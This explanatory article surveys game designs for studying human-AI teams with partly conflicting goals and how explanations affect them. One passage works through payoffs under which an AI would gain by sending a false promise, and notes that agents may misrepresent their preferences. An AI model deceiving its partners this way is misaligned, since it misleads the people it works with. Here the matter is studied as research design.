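# Human-AI teamwork games with divergent goals, and what they show about explanations

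## What does it mean for a human and an AI teammate to have divergent goals?

Researchers in human-AI teamwork study how people and artificial agents carry out tasks together. Many of their experiments use games. A participant controls one character on a screen, a computer program controls another, and the researchers record what both do and how well they score. Games have explicit rules, and a researcher can change one feature, such as what the program tells its human partner, while keeping everything else the same. A testbed is a reusable game or simulated task of this kind, together with its agents, interface and data logging. One example is the cooking game Overcooked, in which players prepare and deliver soup.

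In most of these games, the human and the AI win or lose together. In *What Types of Human-AI Teams Exist?*, Hughes and Habli (2026) reviewed 54 experimental studies from papers that appeared before April 2025 and coded each study for the kinds of work the humans and the AI did. None of the studies involved negotiation, their category for parties in conflict trying to reach an agreement, because none had a human and an AI that intentionally held opposing views. This may be partly because Hughes and Habli searched for the phrase "human-AI team", and the definitions of human-AI teaming they quote require a common goal, so research on partners with conflicting interests may well use other terms. Even so, what researchers know about AI teammates comes largely from teams with a shared goal.

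A human and an AI teammate have divergent goals when the game rewards them for different outcomes, though each may still gain from cooperating. Outside the laboratory, teammates will not always share the same goals. *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (2022) notes that purely team-minded agents may not be possible when different manufacturers design the agents, or when a group mixes people and AI systems. *Orchestrating Human-AI Teams* (2025) models a mixed team in which each worker has its own reward function, so a worker can put its own tasks ahead of the project.

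### Policies, rewards and the range of games

The usual formal description of such a game is a Markov game. Du, Leibo and colleagues (2023), in *A Review of Cooperation in Multi-agent Learning*, define it for any number of players. With one human (H) and one AI (A) it consists of:

- a set of states, where a state s describes the whole situation at one moment, such as where everyone stands and which doors are open;
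- a set of actions for each player;
- a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the game moves from state s to state s′ when the players take the pair of actions a;
- two reward functions, R_H(s, a) and R_A(s, a), which give the points that each player can expect from that pair of actions in that state;
- a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which makes later points count for less.

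A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in every state. Each player looks for the policy that maximizes its own expected total reward, the sum of γᵗR over all time steps t. Each player's reward depends on both players' actions, so neither can work out its best policy without some expectation of what the other will do. An AI "prefers" an outcome only in the sense that its reward function gives that outcome more points.

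The relation between R_H and R_A determines what kind of game it is. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) describes a range from games of pure common interest, where anything that raises one player's payoff also raises the other's, to games of pure conflict, such as chess, where one side's gain is always the other's loss. Everything in between is a mixed-motive game, where the players' interests agree on some matters and clash on others. Mixed-motive games are by far the largest group. If two players have two options each and rank the four possible results, there are 144 distinct games, and the paper notes that the overwhelming majority contain at least some common interest.

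The players' goals conflict when some outcome is better for one and worse for the other, and each player pursues its own total reward. Reward functions can differ without causing a conflict. If the human earns ten points whenever the AI earns one, both players still rank every outcome the same way. Du and colleagues also describe a cooperative setting in which each agent has a distinct and perhaps private reward function, but all of them work to raise the average reward.

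### Four situations that look alike

In a game set in a damaged building with trapped people and crates of supplies, a participant might see the AI's character walk past a trapped person towards a crate. Several different designs could produce this behavior, and only one of them involves divergent goals.

The AI may have a different reward from the human. For example, the human may score points for people and the AI for crates. Full information does not remove this conflict, because a participant who knows the AI's full reward function still wants the AI to turn round when it heads for a crate.

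The human and the AI may also share a score while the AI has a hidden goal that the human must infer. For example, only the AI may know which crate contains medicine the team needs. In this case, sharing information solves the problem. Dafoe and colleagues illustrate this with two researchers choosing a problem to work on. One prefers problem C, and the other would happily work on either, provided they work together. The best outcome is the same for both, but the flexible researcher may not know the other's preference and may pick problem D, which leaves both worse off.

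A third possibility is that the human and the AI share a fully known goal but prefer different strategies. For example, both players may score for every person they bring out of a building, but the AI gathers equipment before it starts the rescues, while the participant prefers to clear the building floor by floor. Either plan might work if both followed it. *Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives a simpler example in which two colleagues want to eat together in a town with three equally good restaurants. Each gets 3 points if they meet at one of them and nothing if they go to different ones. Neither objects to the other's choice, but they need to know it in order to meet.

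Finally, the players may simply have different roles, with the AI carrying supplies. A role is what a player does, while a reward defines what counts as success for that player. Hughes and Habli distinguish functional roles, where team members have different skills and could not swap, from divisional roles, where each member does one part but could do any of them. In one rescue simulation in their review, the AI clears rubble and enters buildings while the human assesses and treats the victims, but both share the single goal of rescuing them. Players can also have identical roles and opposite goals, as in chess.

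Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026), in *Teaming Up with AI*, distinguish coordination, which means settling who does what and in which order, from cooperation, which means giving each party a reason to put the common goal above its own interest. Drivers coordinate when they agree which side of the road to drive on, and they cooperate when they stay there even though crossing over would let them overtake. Hidden goals, clashing strategies and different roles are coordination problems, while different rewards add a cooperation problem.

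A goal can also be both divergent and hidden if the AI has a different reward that the participant doesn't know about. If the pair scores badly in such a game, the score alone does not show whether the participant misunderstood the AI or understood it and declined to help.

### What an explanation can tell, and how to measure its effect

An explanation is information, given by or about the AI, that helps a person understand what it does, intends, believes or values. In the damaged building, the AI's partner might get a status explanation, which gives the AI's current or next task ("I am going to the crate in room 4"). An explanation of the reason adds why ("The person in room 2 needs the medicine in it"). An explanation of belief gives what the AI thinks is true, perhaps about its partner ("I think you are heading for room 2"). An explanation of interests gives what the AI is rewarded for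 ("I score for crates and not for people"). A status explanation may be all that a team with a common goal needs, but the listener cannot tell from it whether the goal is common.

Researchers can then measure how well the person understands the agent or how well the pair plays. *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Gyevnar and Towers, 2025) lists tests for both. To test understanding, a participant predicts the agent's next action, its next sub-goal or its overall goal. To test teamwork, the researcher records the task score, the time taken, and the number of conflicts between agents, such as blocking each other or attempting the same sub-task. The paper's example for teamwork is a small grid world where a human plays a farming villager and an AI controls a soldier. The soldier announces that it will cross a bridge because a monster is approaching.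 The villager moves closer so that the soldier can fight and guard at once, which should raise the final score. This example illustrates a proposed measurement, not an experimental result, and the two players have different roles but a common goal. Gyevnar and Towers warn that a team can score well without any explanation, so a high score alone is not evidence that the explanation worked.

Joint performance is how well the human and the AI do together on the task, measured by joint score, steps, time or success rate. Participants' ratings of trust, workload or teamwork quality are subjective and do not measure joint performance. When players with divergent goals have individual scores, the joint score is usually the sum of the two. This sum treats a point for the AI as worth the same as a point for the human, and it does not show who got the points. AIhub's *Agent Teaming in Mixed-Motive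 Situations* (2024) lists the measurement of mixed-motive situations among the research challenges discussed at an October 2023 symposium on such teams.

### An example: Rescue or Collect

Even a game with a single decision shows how an announcement can help both players and still favour one of them. This is the smallest kind of Markov game, with one state and one time step. The payoffs below are invented and no participant has played for them, so this example of partly conflicting goals is theoretical.

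The human and the AI choose at the same time whether to rescue a trapped person or collect supplies. A rescue takes two players, so anyone who attempts it alone earns nothing. Collecting works better with two, but a player who does it alone still earns some points. Each cell lists the human's points, then the AI's, then their sum as the joint score.

| | AI rescues | AI collects |
|---|---|---|
| **Human rescues** | 10, 4 (sum 14) | 0, 3 (sum 3) |
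| **Human collects** | 2, 0 (sum 2) | 3, 8 (sum 11) |

An outcome is stable, or a Nash equilibrium, if neither player can gain by changing only its own choice. If both rescue, switching alone to Collect would lower the human's payoff from 10 to 2, or the AI's from 4 to 3. If both collect, switching alone to Rescue would lower the human's payoff from 3 to 0, or the AI's from 8 to 0. In each of the other two cells, either player would gain by switching alone. The game therefore has two stable outcomes, and the players disagree about which is better because the human earns most when both rescue and the AI earns most when both collect.

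Without communication, the natural failure is for each player to aim for its own favourite. The human rescues, the AI collects, and the joint score is 3. The game has one other equilibrium, in which both players choose at random, with the human rescuing with probability 8/9 and the AI with probability 3/11. The human then rescues while the AI collects in about 65% of games, and the expected joint score is about 6.3.

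If the AI announces "I will collect" before the choice, a human who believes it compares 0 points for rescuing alone with 3 for collecting, and collects. The joint score rises from 3 to 11 because the human gains 3 points and the AI gains 5.

The human has reason to believe the AI's announcement, "I will collect," even though it is cheap talk, meaning that sending it does not directly change the payoffs or bind the AI. Farrell and Rabin argue that such messages can still carry information, especially if they are self-committing and self-signaling. A message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to follow through once the listener believes it. It is self-signaling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. "I will collect" passes both tests. If the human believes the message and collects, the AI earns 8 by collecting and 0 by rescuing, so it will collect.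 An AI that planned to rescue would not want to send the message, because the human would collect instead of helping with the rescue, and the AI would earn 0 instead of 4.

But "I will rescue" also passes both tests. If the human believes it and rescues, the AI earns 4 points by keeping its word and 3 by breaking it. An AI that secretly meant to collect would want the human to collect too, since it would then earn 8 points instead of 3, so it has no reason to lie. The AI therefore has two credible messages, one worth 8 points to it and the other worth 4. If it maximises its own reward, it sends "I will collect" and both players collect, for a joint score of 11 when 14 was available. The human does better than in the mismatch but scores 7 points less than in their best outcome.

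The outcome depends on who can speak. If only the human can send a message, "I will rescue" is credible by the same reasoning, the AI's best reply is to rescue, and the joint score is 14. If both speak at once and each names its favourite, the messages cancel out. In *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, Farrell (1987) studied similar payoffs and found that cheap talk brings partial coordination, but cannot bring complete coordination if the game involves even a small amount of conflict. Farrell and Rabin report Rabin's result that with enough rounds of talk, in every plausible equilibrium, each player can expect at least what it would get in the other's favourite stable outcome. In this game, that is at least 3 points for the human and 4 for the AI.

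### When the promise to rescue stops being credible

If the AI earns 5 instead of 3 when it collects while the human rescues, that cell becomes (0, 5). Everything else stays the same, including the best total of 14.

If the AI says "I will rescue" and the human believes it, the AI earns 4 by keeping the promise and 5 by breaking it, so the message is no longer self-committing. Whatever the human does, the AI earns more by collecting (5 rather than 4 if the human rescues, 8 rather than 0 if the human collects), and the only stable outcome left is for both players to collect. A human who knows the payoffs should ignore the promise and collect.

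Deceit is not the cause, because at 5 points the AI still does better when the human collects too, so it has no reason to make a false promise. It would be tempted to deceive only if collecting alone gave it more than 8 points. At 9, for example, it would do best if the human rescued alone, so it would have a reason to send a false "I will rescue" to anyone who might believe it.

Changing the payoffs can make the promise credible, but more talk cannot, because talk does not change what the AI earns afterwards. If both players switch from collecting to rescuing, the human gains 7 points and the AI loses 4, so the human could offer the AI 5 points on condition that it rescues. The human would then have 5 points and the AI 9, which is better for each than the 3 and 8 they get when both collect. This requires a binding agreement, which few games of this kind offer.

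These conclusions assume strictly rational players who know both reward functions. Farrell and Rabin doubt that people reason so strictly. They discuss the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters do best if both go after the stag, but a hunter who plans to catch rabbits still gains if the other goes after the stag. The message "I plan to hunt stag" is therefore self-committing but not self-signaling. The game theorist Robert Aumann concluded that for this reason it should have no effect, but Farrell and Rabin suspect that it would do a good deal to help the hunters coordinate. They add that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory suggests they should.

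The assumption that players know the payoffs is the more serious one for human-AI games. The AI can say "I will rescue" whether its payoff for collecting alone is 3 or 5, but the participant should believe the promise only if the payoff is 3, and so needs to know the AI's interests. If the AI reports those interests, the report is also cheap talk, and Dafoe and colleagues note that conflicting incentives can give agents a reason to misrepresent their preferences as well as their plans. The researcher can remove this difficulty by disclosing the payoffs, or by building the explanation directly from the program's plan so that it cannot be false, as long as the participant knows it was built that way.

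## How do researchers build games in which the two want different things?

Researchers can make goals diverge by giving the human and the AI different reward functions. But if each player can reach its goal alone, the two have no reason to work together, so most designs make each player depend on something the other controls.

### Separate scores in Colored Trails

Grosz, Kraus and colleagues built the board game Colored Trails to study this kind of dependence, and introduced it in *The Influence of Social Dependencies on Decision-Making* (2004). Each player moves a piece across a board of colored squares towards a goal square, and gives up a chip of the matching color for each square it enters. The chips stand for skills or equipment, and the path stands for a task. Usually at least one player lacks a color it needs and has to offer another player a trade.

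In *Agent Decision-Making in Open Mixed Networks*, Gal, Grosz and colleagues (2010) scored each player only on its own result. A player got 100 points for reaching the goal or 50 for falling short, gained 5 for each chip left over, and lost 10 for each square still to go. On one board, a player labeled "me" starts three squares from the goal and lacks a purple chip, while a player labeled "sun" starts two squares away and lacks a cyan one. Each holds four chips, including the one the other needs. The table shows each player's score under these rules for several possible deals, along with the joint score, which is the sum of the two.

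| Deal | "Me" | "Sun" | Joint score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 40 | 50 | 90 |
| Purple for cyan, one for one | 105 | 110 | 215 |
| The same, but "sun" adds its two spare chips | 115 | 100 | 215 |
| The same, but "me" adds its one spare chip | 100 | 115 | 215 |

(The paper gives 110 and 120 for the one-for-one swap, which does not fit its own rule.) Both players do far better with any deal in the table than with no deal, so they share an interest in trading. But a spare chip is worth 5 points to whoever ends up with it, so their interests are exactly opposed over who gets it.

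Grosz and colleagues added a way to adjust the size of this conflict. If a player's base score is what it earns by its own performance, its final score is

score = base score + w × (average base score of the other players).

In a two-player game where each player's score includes w times the partner's points, someone who gives away a spare chip loses 5 points and gets 5w back. The players' scores are separate at w = 0 and identical at w = 1, where they share a goal.

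In the experiment, 208 computer science students played 143 games in groups of four. On a board where everyone needed help and nobody could see the others' chips, the average base score was 161 at w = 0 and 177 at w = 0.1. Across all the games, significantly more players reached the goal when w was above zero. The students played only with each other, so the results are evidence about how people with partly conflicting goals play together, but not about how people play with an AI.

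A payoff table like the one for Rescue or Collect would be easier to build than a board, but it may change how people behave. Gal and colleagues gave 32 people the same bargaining problems, which half saw on a Colored Trails board and half as a table of payoffs. Proposers offered the other player an average gain of 47.6 points on the board and 36 with the table. They made the offer that game theory predicts, which keeps as much as possible for the proposer, 13 times on the board and 57 times with the table. These pairs were also human, with separate scores.

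### Private information and promises that do not bind

Partners who share a score can tell each other which chips they hold, but players with separate scores may have a reason not to. "Sun", for example, can expect a request for its two spare chips once "me" knows about them.

Grosz and colleagues hid the chips in most of their games. They reasoned that players who can see everything can work out how each deal would change every score, so helping becomes a calculation. When they showed the chips, average scores rose, but a smaller share of players gave chips away without getting any back. Grosz and colleagues suggest that players may be less willing to give chips freely when everyone's needs are visible.

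Promises in these games were not binding. The players talked first and moved afterwards, and the game delivered all chips at once when the talking phase ended, so a player could agree to a swap and then send nothing. If scores are separate and the number of rounds is fixed, game theory predicts that players will exchange no chips, but the students did exchange them. On one board, one player could reach the goal without help, and the other three depended on that player. Only 11 percent of the people who played the independent role stayed out of all exchanges.

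The researcher can also make agreements binding. In *Colored Trails* (Gal, Grosz and colleagues, 2005), players can send messages to propose an exchange of chips, commit to one, retract a commitment, or request or suggest a path. Sending the chips is a separate action, and a setting determines whether players must keep their commitments. A researcher can therefore run the same game with and without binding agreements, such as the side payment in Rescue or Collect.

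A player's goal can also be private. In the worker-fetcher game, for example, one player has to work out the other's goal.

### Contested resources

Players can also conflict because they draw on the same supply. *M3-BENCH* (2026), a set of mixed-motive games for testing language-model agents, includes a harvesting game in which four players share a stock that regrows after each of 12 rounds. Each player takes between 0 and 10 units per round, and the stock collapses if they use it up. A player who takes one more unit keeps all of it, but everyone shares the loss of regrowth.

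The benchmark's public goods game expresses the same conflict in points. Each of five players gets 10 points per round and can put any number of them into a common pot, which the game multiplies by 1.6. Under the usual rule, the players then split the pot equally, so each point a player contributes returns 0.32 points to that player and 1.6 to the group as a whole. If everyone contributes everything, each player gets 16 points. A player who keeps all 10 points while the other four contribute everything gets 22.8. No humans play in M3-BENCH, so it provides no evidence about people, but a human-AI study could use its rules.

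*Team cooperation dynamics in mixed-motive teams*, a research project on human-AI teams, has people play an online game. Players choose between selfish actions, which earn them more but drain a shared team resource, and cooperative actions, which help the team but earn them less. Teammates can message each other during play. Teams whose members started with the same motives cooperated steadily, while trust and cooperation fluctuated more in teams with mismatched motives. When the mismatch lasted, even the cooperative players ended up with low trust ratings. The project's account leaves out the payoffs, the sample sizes and whether the teammates were people or programs, so these findings are only suggestive for human-AI play.

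In *Confronting barriers to human-robot cooperation*, Whiting, Gautam and colleagues (2020) designed a resource-sharing game for people and robots in which players had to balance efficiency, fairness and risk. Messages also mattered in this game. Pairs of people and pairs of robots both usually learned an efficient but risky form of cooperation when they could communicate, though robot pairs often learned it without communication too.

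### A safe exit or a risky joint catch

Pig Chase is a computer version of the stag hunt. In *Computational Cognitive Modeling to understand the effects of Racializing AI*, Dulam and Dancy (2025) had each participant play it with an AI partner on a small grid. The pair could catch a pig together for 25 points, or the participant could leave through an exit for 5. Every action took 1 point off the score, and a trial ended after 25 actions.

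Because each action loses points, the chase is a gamble. Suppose a successful chase takes 10 actions and leaves 15 points, walking to the exit takes 3 actions and leaves 2, and a failed chase uses up all 25 actions and loses 25 points. The chase is the better choice only if it succeeds more than about two times in three.

Dulam and Dancy tested whether people cooperate differently with an AI if they believe it learned from people of a particular race. They recruited 1,008 people and analyzed data from 935. The belief alone had no significant effect on scores, but its effect varied with the participants' own race. Participants caught the pig in 67 percent of trials, left through the exit in 12 percent and ran out of actions in 21 percent. The rate of voluntary exits may be much lower than 12 percent, because the instructions told everyone to take the exit in one of the 12 trials that counted,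 as an attention check, and Dulam and Dancy do not mention excluding that trial. If everyone followed that instruction, it alone would produce an exit rate of about 8 percent.

The AI in this study had no competing interest. In every trial it used A*, a standard path-finding algorithm, to move towards the pig, and it never tried to leave. A participant might have feared that the AI would abandon the chase, but the best plan was the same for both. Pig Chase as Dulam and Dancy ran it is therefore closer to a shared-goal game with a tempting way out. For the goals to diverge, the AI would need its own score and would have to earn more by leaving than from its share of the pig.

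PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026), a news report on experiments with over three thousand people, says that participants in a stag hunt leaned towards the safe option when their partner was ChatGPT. One possible reason they were more cautious than participants in Pig Chase is that Pig Chase players could watch their partner head for the pig before committing themselves.

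### Coins and a partner trained to weigh the other's reward

A researcher can also keep the rules fixed and change how much the AI's training rewards it for the other player's success. McKee, Bai and Fiske (2022) did this with the game Coins in *Warmth and Competence in Human-Agent Cooperation*. Two players of different colors move around a small room where coins in both colors appear at random, and a player picks up a coin by stepping on it. In their first study, a player gained 1 point for any coin, but taking a coin of the other player's color also made the other player lose 2 points. A player always does better in the short run by taking every coin in reach, but the pair does best if each player takes only its own color.

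People react more strongly to losses than to gains, so McKee and colleagues removed the negative scores in two further studies by adding 2 points to every payoff.

| Coin taken | First study: taker, other player | Later studies: taker, other player |
|---|---|---|
| Taker's own color | 1, 0 | 3, 2 |
| Other player's color | 1, −2 | 3, 0 |

McKee and colleagues describe the two versions as the same dilemma, but this holds only if a player who takes the other's coin takes one that its owner would otherwise have collected. In that case, the taker gains 1 point and the owner loses 3 in both versions. If the owner would never have reached the coin, the owner lost 2 points in the first study and nothing in the later ones, so the later version is a somewhat milder conflict.

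The AI partners learned by reinforcement learning, playing many rounds and shifting towards actions that brought more reward. How the reward depended on the other player's points was set by Social Value Orientation, an angle on a graph with the agent's own points on the horizontal axis and the other player's on the vertical axis. At 0 degrees only the agent's own points counted, and at 45 degrees the training favored an equal balance between the two. When trained against copies of themselves, the 0-degree agents quickly learned to collect coins but never learned to leave the other player's color alone, and their joint score (the sum of both players' points) stayed around zero. The 45-degree agents learned more slowly and collected fewer coins, but they avoided the other player's color and their joint score rose markedly.

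McKee and colleagues also varied the agents' skill. For half the agents, they replaced each chosen action with probability 0.5, which made these agents clumsy. This gave four partners, each either selfish or prosocial and either steady or clumsy.

In the first two studies, 101 and 99 participants each played 12 one-minute rounds and met all four partners. After each round they rated how warm, well-intentioned, competent and intelligent the partner was, and after every second round they said which of the last two partners they preferred. In the third study, 301 participants played one round with a single partner and then chose whether to play the next round with it or alone. Participants rated the prosocial agents as warmer and the steady agents as more competent. The agents explained nothing, yet a minute of play was enough for people to form an impression of whether an agent's interests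 fitted their own, so an explanation of interests in such a game has to improve on that impression.

Participants' ratings of a partner's warmth and competence were better predictors of which partner they preferred than the points they had scored with it. In the first study, R², a measure of fit between 0 and 1, was 0.44 for the ratings and 0.36 for the score. It was 0.50 and 0.21 in the second study, and 0.24 and 0.10 in the third, where participants had to act on their preference. In all three studies, participants preferred partners that seemed warm. They somewhat preferred partners that seemed less competent in the first two studies, and perceived competence made no significant difference in the third. McKee and colleagues did not expect this result for competence. It may be partly because a skilled selfish agent takes more of the participant's coins than a clumsy one, and participants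 did prefer the clumsy selfish agent to the skilled one.

Participants and the AI had conflicting goals in this experiment, and they played together throughout. But the main outcomes were subjective ratings and the choice of partner, not joint performance.

### What would have to change in shared-goal testbeds

McKee and colleagues contrast Coins with games of pure common interest, such as Overcooked-AI, a research version of the cooking game Overcooked. Two cooks in a small kitchen put onions into a pot, wait for the soup to cook, fill a dish and deliver it. Both get the same points for every delivery. They have to stay out of each other's way and, in some kitchens, pass items across a counter.

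In Blocks World for Teams, players search rooms for colored blocks and bring them to a drop zone in a fixed color order. Players can see only the blocks in the room they are in, and only one player can be in a room at a time, so it helps to tell teammates which blocks are where. In the Minecraft missions of Artificial Social Intelligence for Successful Teams, a US defense research program, players rescue victims from a damaged building for a team score. In all of these games, an AI that withholds help or information lowers its own score too.

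The smallest change that would split the goal is a new reward for one of the players. The variants below are illustrations.

| Testbed | Changed rewards | What the players would then compete for |
|---|---|---|
| Overcooked-AI | The human scores for onion soup and the AI for tomato soup | Pots, dishes and counter space |
| Blocks World for Teams | Each player has its own color sequence to complete | Blocks that both sequences need, and access to rooms |
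| Minecraft rescue | The human scores for victims and the AI for mapping rooms | The time of a partner whose help each needs to clear rubble |

Researchers have to retrain or rewrite the AI for its new reward, not just change the points on the screen, because an AI trained on the shared score would keep making whichever soup raised that score. The players must also still need each other. Two cooks with different recipes could ignore each other for the whole game if the kitchen had enough pots for both. But if the human can reach only the tomatoes and the AI only the onions, each depends on the other for its own soup, much as the players in Colored Trails depend on each other's chips.

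Asiala, McCarthy and Huang (2023), in *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams*, compared existing testbeds and considered interdependence among team members probably the most important difference between them. It ranges from teams whose members work separately and whose result is just the sum of what each produces, as in a call center, to teams in which everyone exchanges information and resources with everyone else. They also list conflicts between individual and team goals among the features a testbed should have.

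Researchers could also start from a game that already contains a conflict instead of converting a cooperative one. *The Morality Game* (2026) presents an online multiplayer platform meant to standardize and speed up research on cooperation.

### Scripted, learned and language-model partners

The choice of partner determines how precisely the researcher knows the AI's goal, and therefore what a truthful explanation of its behavior would be.

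A scripted partner follows rules the researcher wrote. The partner in Pig Chase treats every participant alike, and "I am taking the shortest path to the pig" would describe exactly what it does. Scripts can also set a level of cooperation. Grosz and colleagues wrote one Colored Trails agent that never gave chips away and another that almost always agreed to requests and offered two chips for one when it needed help. When four copies of the same agent played on the board where everyone needed help, the uncooperative agents averaged 36 points and the highly cooperative ones averaged 237.

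But a scripted agent is limited by its author's idea of how to play. Grosz and colleagues asked students to write agents for the game, and most of these agents were much less helpful than the students' peers were when playing it themselves. Among players who needed no help, 81 percent of the student-written agents took no part in any exchange, compared with 11 percent of the people. A simple script also does not adapt, so the Pig Chase partner keeps chasing the pig even when the participant is walking to the exit.

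Gal and colleagues (2010) wrote more flexible rules for a version of Colored Trails with repeated rounds and non-binding promises. Their agent tracked how often its partner offered more chips than it requested, and what share of the promised chips the partner delivered. As these figures rose, the agent gave more weight to the partner's score. The researchers set the weights by hand, so they could still state exactly why the agent became more generous.

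A learned partner gets its behavior from data or from repeated play. For another version of Colored Trails, Gal and colleagues trained a model on 192 games between people to predict whether a person would accept an offer. The model computes a weighted sum, u, of four quantities: the responder's gain, the gain of both players together, how far ahead of the proposer the responder would end up, and how much more the responder would gain than the proposer. The probability that the person accepts is 1/(1 + e⁻ᵘ), which is one half when u is zero and approaches one as u grows. The researchers assumed two types of people with different weights. The agent then makes the offer with the highest expected score for itself, counting both its score if the person accepts and its score if the person refuses.

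Ten people tested the learned agent in 21 rounds in which each player scored separately. It earned 2,880 points, compared with 2,100 for an agent that made the offers game theory predicts and 2,440 for people in the same role. In one round, the game-theory agent proposed a deal worth 180 points to itself and 160 to the human, who refused it despite getting only 150 without a deal. The learned agent proposed 170 for each, and the human accepted. The learned agent's only goal was its own score, but it earned more by considering what people find acceptable. The sample was small, and the agent's lead over the human proposers was not significant at the usual 5 percent level.

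Learned partners take more data or training to build and are harder to explain. The Colored Trails agent needed human games to learn from, and each Coins agent trained for 50 million steps. With a reinforcement-learning agent, the researcher knows the reward exactly but not how the trained network turns it into moves. "I score only for my own points" would therefore be a true explanation of a 0-degree agent's interests, but an explanation of why it turned left at a particular moment would be an approximation.

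Language-model partners can bargain and make promises in ordinary language, and a researcher can change their character by rewriting their instructions. This makes them useful for games that depend on conversation, such as Diplomacy or Communicate Out of Prison. *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents* (2024) reports a preregistered experiment in which 1,152 people played social dilemmas with language-model agents and could communicate with them. The agents had selfish, cooperative or fair personas. Only the fair agents got people to cooperate about as often as people do with each other, even though these agents, like human players, occasionally broke agreements made before the game. The study measured actual play between partners whose goals partly conflicted, but it varied the agents' personas, not explanations of them.

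A persona is a written instruction, so the AI has no reward function to disclose unless the researcher adds one, and the model may not follow the persona in every round. Its explanations are also less reliable than those taken directly from a script's plan, because the text a language model generates may not match its next move. To test whether true explanations help, a researcher would have to check each message against the move that followed, or let a script choose the moves and use the model only to put them into words.

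Participants' beliefs about their partner can also matter, whatever type of partner it is. Karpus, Shirai and colleagues, in *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, found that participants in the United States cooperated significantly less with artificial agents than with humans in two economic games, while participants in Japan cooperated equally with both. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), by contrast, labeling a teammate as an AI made little difference. People in groups with such a teammate rated the group's fairness and trustworthiness much as people in all-human groups did, and the group's behavior predicted cooperation better than the label did. Players saw only the group's combined result, so they could not tell what the AI had contributed. In a two-player game, participants who lose points know that their partner took them.

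## How do scoring, payment and the interface affect what a study can show?

Participants may resent a partner for taking their points, but only if the game gives them individual points. So even after writing two different reward functions, a researcher still has to decide how to score participants, what to pay them for and what to show on the screen. Any of these choices can reduce or increase the conflict.

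### Summed, team-only and separate scores

Suppose a participant can reach either of two moving targets, worth 12 and 5 points, but not both, and the AI can reach only the 12-point target. If each player tries to maximize its own score, the participant takes the 12 points and the AI gets nothing. If both try to maximize their combined score, the participant should take the 5-point target and leave the 12-point target to the AI, for a total of 17.

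A team-only score credits the team and gives neither player individual points, as Overcooked does for each delivery. It rewards the same choice as a summed score. But with a summed score, the participant may see that the AI has 12 points and they have 5, and this may bother them. A team-only score shows no such gap, and a player who does nothing looks as successful as one who does all the work.

In Rescue or Collect, giving both players the sum of their scores removes the disagreement, because both then want the outcome worth 14 and only have to coordinate on it. A study of divergent goals therefore needs individual scores that the players care about. The researcher can still add these up afterwards to measure joint performance, without showing participants the sum.

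### When the payment changes the goal

The AI follows its reward function or script, but a participant may try to earn the most money instead of the highest score. Suppose researchers give the players separate scores in Rescue or Collect, then pay the participant a bonus based on the sum of the two. If the pair collects instead of rescuing, the participant's own score falls from 10 to 3, but the sum falls only from 14 to 11. A participant who cares about the bonus loses 3 points by giving way to the AI, not 7, so the conflict is weaker than it looks from the separate scores.

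If a participant earns b cents for each of their own points and c cents for each of the AI's, the ratio c/b plays the same role as the weight w in Colored Trails. For example, if a study pays 10 cents per individual point and another 10 cents per point of the summed score, the participant earns 20 cents for each of their own points and 10 cents for each of the AI's. The weight is then 0.5, even if the instructions call the scores separate.

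A prize for beating the AI causes a different problem. In Rescue or Collect, the participant finishes ahead whenever the AI rescues (10 to 4, or 2 to 0) and behind whenever it collects (0 to 3, or 3 to 8). The AI's choice alone decides whether the participant wins the prize, so the participant has no financial reason to prefer 10 points to 2. These examples are calculations rather than experimental results, but a researcher can run the same check on any payment scheme before recruiting anyone.

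Payment schemes differ even among studies in which the human and the AI share a goal. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Mayer, Song and colleagues, 2025) paid a flat 5 dollars for a 25-minute experiment, so participants had no financial reason to pursue the team score the instructions asked for. Two other studies used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which a team can score up to 25 points. *Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) paid everyone 10 dollars and gave the highest scorer another 50. That bonus may have encouraged players near the top to gamble and given the others little reason to try harder. *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2025) paid 5 dollars plus 1 dollar for each point of the participant's average team score. Of the three schemes, this one fits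 a shared goal best, because every extra point is worth the same to everyone.

### What the screen shows

Mayer and colleagues' game has most of the interface elements that matter here. A participant and an AI each control a square in a circular area and use it to intercept moving targets worth between 0 and 15 points. The participant clicks on a target, and the game steers the participant's square to the best point of interception. A panel beside the playing area lists the participant's score, the AI's score and their sum, the team score. Colored markers show which target each player is pursuing.

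The score panel influences what participants care about. With only a team score, they can't easily tell who is ahead. Adding individual scores may lead them to compare themselves with the AI, even though the goal is shared.

A target marker works like a status explanation that is always visible. In a game with separate scores, it would also show each player which target to take from the other. Participants lose time if they signal a false target, because the square heads for the marked target until they click elsewhere, so their marker isn't quite cheap talk.

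A message bar can present a status explanation in words, as text or audio. It can also give reasons or interests, which a marker can't, but reading it takes attention away from the game. In a fast game, an explanation may therefore help a participant understand the AI but still lower the score.

The researcher also has to choose whether information is always visible or appears on demand, as with a display of the AI's beliefs that participants can open. An on-demand display interrupts less, but participants decide whether to use it. Those who open it often may be more motivated or more confused than the rest, so a comparison with those who don't open it is weak evidence of the display's effect. It is safer to compare everyone who had access to the display with everyone who did not, and to log how often people opened it.

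Practice rounds matter because people improve as they play. In the 2021 Hanabi study, participants played one familiarization game, then three games with each of two AI partners. Their scores rose significantly from the first set of three to the second. Siu and colleagues had varied which partner came first, so this learning did not favor either AI. In the 2025 study, participants played four games with each partner, and the researchers excluded the first, an unpaid test game, from the analysis. When goals diverge, a long practice period may also teach participants what they were supposed to learn from an explanation of the agent's interests, since people playing Coins could judge an agent's intentions after a minute.

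Comprehension checks raise a similar problem. The 2025 Hanabi study showed participants pictures of game situations, asked questions about them, explained the answers and screened out people who made too many mistakes. In a mixed-motive game, the check should also cover the payoffs, since a participant who thinks the score is shared isn't playing the intended game. But asking what the AI earns gives the control group the explanation the researcher wants to test. One solution is to test everyone on their own payoffs before play and ask about the AI's payoffs only afterwards.

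### Individual scores in a game with a shared goal

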